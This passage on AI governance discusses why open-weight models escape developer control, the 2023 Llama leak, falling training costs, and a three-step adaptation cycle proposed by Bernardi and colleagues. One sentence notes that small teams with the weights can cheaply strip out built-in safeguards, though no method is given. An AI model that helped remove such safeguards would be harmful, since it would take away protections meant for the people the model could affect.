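Halts, rollbacks and defaults depend on the developer controlling the model. If the developer publishes the weights (the numbers that training produces), anyone with suitable computers can run a copy and keep it. A later version with better safeguards doesn't change the copies already downloaded. Bernardi and colleagues note that small teams with access to the weights can also remove built-in safeguards cheaply.

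Keeping weights private is only a partial solution. Meta gave researchers access to its Llama model on request in 2023, and somebody leaked it online within a week. The cost of matching an older model also falls quickly. Training GPT-3 cost an estimated $4.6 million or more in computing in 2020, and two years later another company offered the same performance for a tenth of that. Open weights also have benefits, since outsiders can examine the model and smaller companies can build on it.

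For models like these, Bernardi and colleagues propose adapting society to the technology. Their cycle has three steps:

1. Identify and forecast the risks.
2. Work out possible responses and compare them.
3. Put the best ones in place and measure whether they work.

This is close to the safety learning loop, except that it can start with a forecast instead of an injury. The responses can act at three points. For example, a company with no control over the AI model can protect itself against fraudulent emails the model writes by making its employees' addresses harder to collect, training staff to spot the messages, and limiting what a thief could do with a stolen file.

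The third step is the cycle's weak point. Bernardi and colleagues observe that it took decades to act on smoking after people widely understood the danger, and that institutions may be too slow for AI. They suggest using the lag between the best models and the widely available ones. In cybersecurity, defenders with early access to a frontier model could find and fix flaws before attackers get a similarly capable one. A three-month lag would be about twice the 43 days that the median organisation needs to install a critical patch on every machine, but even a longer lag would not help organisations that never install the patch.
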